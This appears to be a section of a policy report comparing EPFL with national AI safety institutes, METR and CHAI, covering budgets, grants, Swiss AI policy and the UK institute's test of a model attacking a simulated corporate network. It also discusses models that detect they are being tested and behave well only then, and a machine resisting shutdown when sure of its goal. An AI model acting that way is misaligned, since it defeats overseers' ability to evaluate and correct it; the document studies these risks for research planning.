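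The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025. NIST (2026) wants the centre to promote American interests abroad as well as rigorous measurement. In May, NIST (2026) invited organisations with relevant technical skills to join its AI consortium, and restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Consortium members sign a research agreement with NIST. EPFL's researchers could contribute their knowledge of testing AI agents, but they would first have to ask whether a foreign university can join.

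Canada's institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre, does some of its work through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds university scientists. CIFAR runs the institute's research programme and committed C$1 million to four alignment projects, each of which can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In 2024, the Canadian government promised the institute C$50 million over five years. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute in late 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

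### METR and CHAI

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, is in some respects a fairer comparison with EPFL than the government institutes are. It tests how well AI agents work on their own, and is best known for measuring the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models and, unlike a government, can't offer them secret knowledge about weapons or hacking in return. It has refused payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. METR can concentrate on the risk of losing control of AI without having to persuade a minister or a faculty that the subject matters, but it has no state budget to fall back on if its donors lose interest.

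The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is more like EPFL. Computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it with colleagues in 2016, helped by about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its main ideas is that a machine should be unsure what people want. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, while an unsure one can treat the attempt as a sign that it has misunderstood them.

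CHAI's professors are as free as EPFL's to choose their research questions, but CHAI recruits specifically for AI safety, so a student who wants to work on it knows where to apply. If a few professors agreed and a donor paid, EPFL could set up something similar without a new law or a government institute.

### Comparing the resources

The British institute gives the fullest account of its resources, so it is the easiest to compare with EPFL.

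| | AI Security Institute | EPFL and the bodies around it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Understand the risks of advanced AI and inform governments | Teaching and research, on questions that professors choose |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | No safety budget. The Swiss AI Initiative gets CHF 5 million from the ETH Board |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | More than 100 professors in AI and machine learning, few of them mainly in safety |
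| Computing | Priority access to national resources worth more than £1.5 billion | A share of 10 to 20 million GPU hours a year on Alps |
| Unreleased models | Access before release to leading models | No regular access |
| Main risks studied | Cyber misuse, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Jailbreaks, misuse of agents, privacy, legal compliance |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes research and software, but also works with security agencies | Academic freedom in law, within the limits of contracts |
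| Grants to outsiders | More than £15 million, apart from its partners' money | Fellowships and computing time |

For the other five organisations, the sensible comparison is of what they do, since official figures for staff and computing are hard to find.

| Organisation | Main work | Support for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| American centre | Measurement standards and tests of models | A consortium that organisations can join |
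| Canadian institute | Research and guidance for evaluators | Grants through CIFAR |
| Australian institute | Advice and testing for the government | Supports Britain's grant programme |
| METR | Tests of what agents can do alone | Public methods and results |
| CHAI | Theory of how machines can learn what people want | Training for students and young researchers |

The British budget is more than ten times the ETH Board's yearly grant to the Swiss AI Initiative, but the two sums pay for different things. The Swiss grant covers all subjects, including medicine and climate, at both universities. If safety's share of the grant matched its 12 to 18% share of projects, it would get CHF 600,000 to 900,000 a year. That figure excludes professors' salaries, SNSF and European grants, and money from foreign foundations, which together probably pay for most of the safety research at EPFL. The British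 budget of £66 million also has to pay for policy advice, which no Swiss laboratory has to provide.

Staff numbers are just as hard to compare. A professor who spends a tenth of the year on safety counts as one person, and so does a government scientist who works on it full-time. Even the British number is uncertain, because The Star counted roughly 100 employees in total and the institute counts more than 100 technical staff alone. The £1.5 billion is the value of computing resources that the institute shares with other users, so it isn't a yearly budget either.

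### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, an American developer, announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could take over a company's computer network. The institute explains its method in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute had built a simulated network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from finding the machines to controlling all of them, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. In each of ten attempts, it could use up to 100 million tokens.

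Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial ones, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory.

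Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three. The rise from three to six could easily be due to chance, but the success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than most real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, badly defended company once it had access, and that its chances against a well-defended one were unknown.

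Suppose EPFL had wanted to run the same test in the same month.

| Requirement | Could EPFL have supplied it? |
|---|---|
| The model | Only with Anthropic's cooperation |
| A network to attack | Yes, but probably after months of work by security specialists |
| Software for running the tests | Yes, since the British institute publishes its own, called Inspect |
| Tokens | Yes, if a funder paid |
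| Staff who understand agents | Yes, from the laboratories that test them |
| Staff who can judge an attack | Yes, from security laboratories or the Cyber-Defence Campus |
| A route to the people who must respond | Partly, through C4DT's contacts with the National Cyber Security Centre |

Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each would use at most 1 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of CHF 10 per million tokens, they would cost up to CHF 10,000, which a laboratory could pay from its own budget. But a result for one model means little without results for others. The institute's comparison covered nine models and could have used about 5.5 billion tokens, which would cost CHF 55,000 at the same price, about a year's salary for a doctoral student.

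Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a laboratory that stopped it at 10 million would have underestimated its abilities. The UK institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Getting early access to the model would have been a bigger problem for EPFL than money. A developer has good reasons to show an unreleased model to a government institute first, because the institute can keep secrets, consult intelligence agencies and warn the operators of power stations. A university can offer skilled staff, but its doctoral students need to publish, and many of them leave after four years. EPFL could have bought access after the release and tested the model then, though a developer may block hacking requests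 from ordinary customers, and the results would have come too late to influence the release.

The simulated network also took preparation. The British institute had tracked AI's hacking abilities since 2023 and built harder tests as models improved. A doctoral student would find it hard to justify spending three years maintaining a test network for a thesis.

### An experiment that needs the training data

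EPFL would be better placed to find out why a model can detect that someone is testing it. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on thousands of web pages about AI tests and recognises their style. The question matters because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass every check and still cause harm afterwards.

The British institute can measure this ability in Mythos Preview, but it can't search Anthropic's training data for the cause unless Anthropic lets it. With Apertus, a researcher can rebuild the data, find the pages about AI tests and remove them. The researcher would then train three small models from scratch: one on all the data, one without those pages, and one with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed instead. The third model would show whether removing any text at all makes a difference.

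All three models would then try to tell test questions from ordinary requests in a mixed set. If the first and third were right 80% of the time and the second only 55%, the pages about tests would explain most of the ability, since guessing gives 50%. If all three reached 80%, the models would be using other clues, such as the unnatural neatness of test questions.

Training three 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each would take about 132,000 GPU hours, roughly a quarter of a typical large grant on Alps. Models of this size may be too weak to recognise tests at all. The researcher should therefore first try the guessing game on the finished Apertus models, which would take only a few hours of computing.

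The British institute could also do this experiment, because the data and code are public and it has priority on large computers. EPFL's advantage is that the people who prepared the data and trained Apertus work there or at ETH Zurich. For unreleased models, however, the developer decides who gets access, and can grant it to the British institute but refuse it to EPFL.

### The Alignment Project

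The British AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which supports research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. At most 7.5% of applications therefore succeeded, compared with 24.5% in the SNSF's autumn 2025 call.

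According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. They had to accept closer supervision than the SNSF's grant holders. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on agreed milestones, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A university therefore has to advance the salaries, and researchers who change a project's direction may have to explain why.

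The institute deliberately looked for research outside computer science. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, including whether it should forget some of what it learns about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome is easier to predict because it follows a known probability distribution. EPFL's Matthieu Wyart uses statistical physics to study how neural networks learn, so a similar fund in Switzerland might attract people who have never thought of themselves as safety researchers.

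It isn't clear whether any of the 60 grants went to Switzerland. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions recipients in eight countries but doesn't name the countries. The recipients identified in that round's announcements include LawZero, a Canadian non-profit organisation, the American universities and two groups on the European continent. One of the European groups is at the Toulouse School of Economics, where Alex Smolin shares a grant on misalignment and trust with a colleague at Northwestern University, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Together with the four Canadian projects, these recipients make up fewer than ten of the 60, so a Swiss laboratory could be among the rest. The institute's full list of awardees would show whether one is.

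The other continental grant went to Maksym Andriushchenko, the former EPFL doctoral student, and his colleagues Sahar Abdelnabi and Jonas Geiping in Tübingen. It pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect that someone is testing them, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Andriushchenko had already worked with the British institute, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*.

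OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud company also support the fund, so its partners include companies whose models the research is meant to make safer. Pooling the money and having experts judge the proposals gives each company less influence than a private contract would. There is still a conflict of interest, because all these companies would benefit if the research made powerful AI easier to sell.

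The British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026. By August, the project was closed to applications and the institute thought a similar programme unlikely that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. It would be risky for a professor at EPFL to plan a four-year doctorate around the project's funding.

The institute's Challenge Fund is another possibility if it opens again. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Its subjects include attempts to bypass safeguards, so a study of how retraining removes a model's refusals would fit well. Applicants must propose research that wouldn't happen without the money, which makes sense for a funder that wants to change what people study, but a professor with other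 grants might have trouble meeting this requirement.

### The case for a dedicated institute

The best reason to have a safety institute is access to models before their release. Some facts about a model are useful only then, while the developer can still fix a fault or keep the model private. British officials learned what Mythos Preview could do from their own colleagues rather than from the company that wanted to sell it. More money for EPFL's laboratories would not guarantee them the same access.

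But this access is largely voluntary. Developers cooperate because they benefit from the testing or want to avoid stricter laws, and they could stop. An institute that depends on their goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass them. The Star's account of safety gaps in every leading model suggests that the British institute hasn't been silenced, but outsiders can't tell what it has agreed to leave out. A law requiring developers to admit inspectors would be better than relying on trust, but Switzerland would have little power to enforce one against companies abroad.

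An institute can also act quickly because its staff already have salaries, computing time and a test network. A manager can move five people to a new model in a morning. A professor who needs new staff for the same work would apply to the SNSF, wait about six months and then start recruiting. EPFL could shorten this delay with a small permanent team of engineers. A laboratory with spare money and a keen doctoral student can already move just as fast on a publicly available model. The institute's own grants weren't especially quick, since about seven months passed between the Alignment Project's launch and the announcement of the recipients.

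The third advantage is that an institute has to answer when a minister asks. Britain's AI Security Institute has direct lines to the Prime Minister's office, according to its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. If a Swiss federal councillor asked whether a new model could help someone attack the electricity grid, C4DT could organise a workshop. Several professors would probably help, but none would have to, and each might reasonably reply that the question lies outside their field.

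A duty to answer ministers also has drawbacks. Ministers mostly ask about this year's models, so research that takes six years can be neglected. They can also change what an institute works on. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped the word from its own. The British institute still works on alignment and control, but its staff have no legal right to continue if a future government objects.

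### The case for universities

A professor at EPFL has such a right, or something close to it. Federal law protects freedom in research, and no minister can tell a laboratory to stop studying a model that a Swiss company has just launched. This protection matters most when the government itself uses the technology. If a ministry bought a system for assessing asylum claims, a professor could publish a study of its errors even if the ministry did not want it published.

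Researchers with this independence from government can still depend on companies. Those in a laboratory where a partner company pays three salaries may be more cautious than a civil servant with a permanent job. Most professors also use their academic freedom to ignore AI safety entirely.

Universities publish more of their work in a form that others can check. The Apertus team released its data, code and intermediate models, while outsiders have to trust much of an institute's work on an unreleased model. The counterargument is that some results should stay private. Canada's institute has argued for openness about a test's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same rule would suit the study of refusals.

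Professors also study a wider range of questions than a government would think to commission. No government would have commissioned West's proposal to train a model on the diary of an imaginary "I", which may turn out to be useful or a waste of computing time. A system with many independent laboratories can tolerate a few bad ideas. However, independence doesn't guarantee variety. EPFL has produced several studies of jailbreaks but almost no work on deception.

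The argument about training is harder to answer. An institute can hire a hundred experts only if universities have educated them, and the British one recruits partly from academia. A Swiss institute founded today would probably compete with EPFL for the same few people. A government that wants an institute in five years should therefore pay for doctoral students now.

The two designs can also be combined. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its national institute, and Canada works through CIFAR. A Swiss version could be a team of 15 or 20 permanent staff at EPFL and ETH Zurich, with a government mandate to answer questions and test models, alongside professors who remain free to disagree with it. C4DT already brings officials and laboratories together, but it would need its own evaluators and a public mandate for this. Developers might still refuse to give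 such a small team early access to their models.

Cooperation with Britain would be cheaper. CIFAR contributed C$1 million, less than one average SNSF project grant, and this brought four Canadian projects into the Alignment Project. Switzerland could offer to pay for Swiss projects in a future round on similar terms. It would gain expertise in alignment, but not a place to send urgent questions.

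### Switzerland and the international network

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Switzerland isn't a member, and because it is outside the EU, it isn't represented through the EU's membership either.

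The network grew out of a statement that governments released at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Britain became its coordinator when the members agreed on the new name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

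Switzerland can use the network's work without being a member. The network's first guide, which anyone at EPFL can follow, explains how independent evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and decide how hard to try to bring out a model's full abilities. The French institute has published advice for evaluators with little money, who should first identify the decision a test is meant to inform, then run a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something. This approach would suit a Swiss laboratory better than copying the British institute. But as a non-member, Switzerland has no place in the meetings where members agree on common methods and show each other their tools.

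Among Switzerland's neighbours, France has a national AI safety institute, and Germany announced in June 2026 that it would set one up on the British model, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

There seems to be no prominent parliamentary proposal for a safety institute in Switzerland, although a think tank or a member of parliament may have suggested one without attracting much attention. Related postulates, which ask the government to examine a question and report on it, have dealt with other subjects. *KI-Strategie für die Sicherheit und Verteidigung der Schweiz (Po. 24.4265)* (Lévêque, 2025) covers a postulate for an AI strategy for security and defence. Another, which datenrecht.ch reproduces in *Postulate Nantermod (26.3383)*, asks which laws slow down the use of the most powerful models, especially American ones, in Swiss companies and public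 offices, and whether the benefits of those laws justify the delay.

A report on that postulate could give the government a reason to want better testing. If officials are to use American models more widely, somebody should check what those models do with confidential files and when they exceed their permissions. The postulate covers obstacles to using AI but not who would do this checking.

### Swiss plans for AI law

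Switzerland has decided against a general AI law like the EU's AI Act. The government wants to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change Swiss law where the treaty requires it. It wants these changes to be specific to particular sectors where possible, with general rules only for matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government wants to adopt Council of Europe AI conventions*. The authorities were to develop binding and non-binding measures for areas including healthcare and autonomous transport by the end of 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*.

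This approach has the same strengths and weaknesses as the EPFL AI Center's decision to treat safety as part of every application. A general-purpose model that deceives its overseers isn't a medical device or a vehicle, so it could be outside every regulator's remit. Sector-specific laws also create demand for sector-specific tests, but relatively little for research on loss of control.

Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU have to follow the AI Act, so compliance research such as COMPL-AI has a market in Switzerland even without a Swiss AI Act. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, copying the Act into Swiss law wouldn't by itself make exports easier, because Switzerland and the EU would also have to amend their agreement on recognising each other's product tests.

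### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva. President Guy Parmelin announced this at the previous summit in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists the summit's two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, a yearly United Nations event on practical uses of AI.

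Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is responsible for carrying out the plans. The summit should cost about CHF 6 million, and the government has promised that sponsors won't have undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Federal Councillor Albert Rösti was confident the summit would succeed despite a rather small budget. The budget does, however, exceed what the ETH Board gives the Swiss AI Initiative in a year.

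Britain launched its safety institute around the first summit in 2023, and the Seoul summit led to the international network of institutes. The Swiss government could likewise use the Geneva summit to apply to join the network and name a body to represent Switzerland, perhaps one that EPFL and ETH Zurich run together. It doesn't appear to have announced any such plan.
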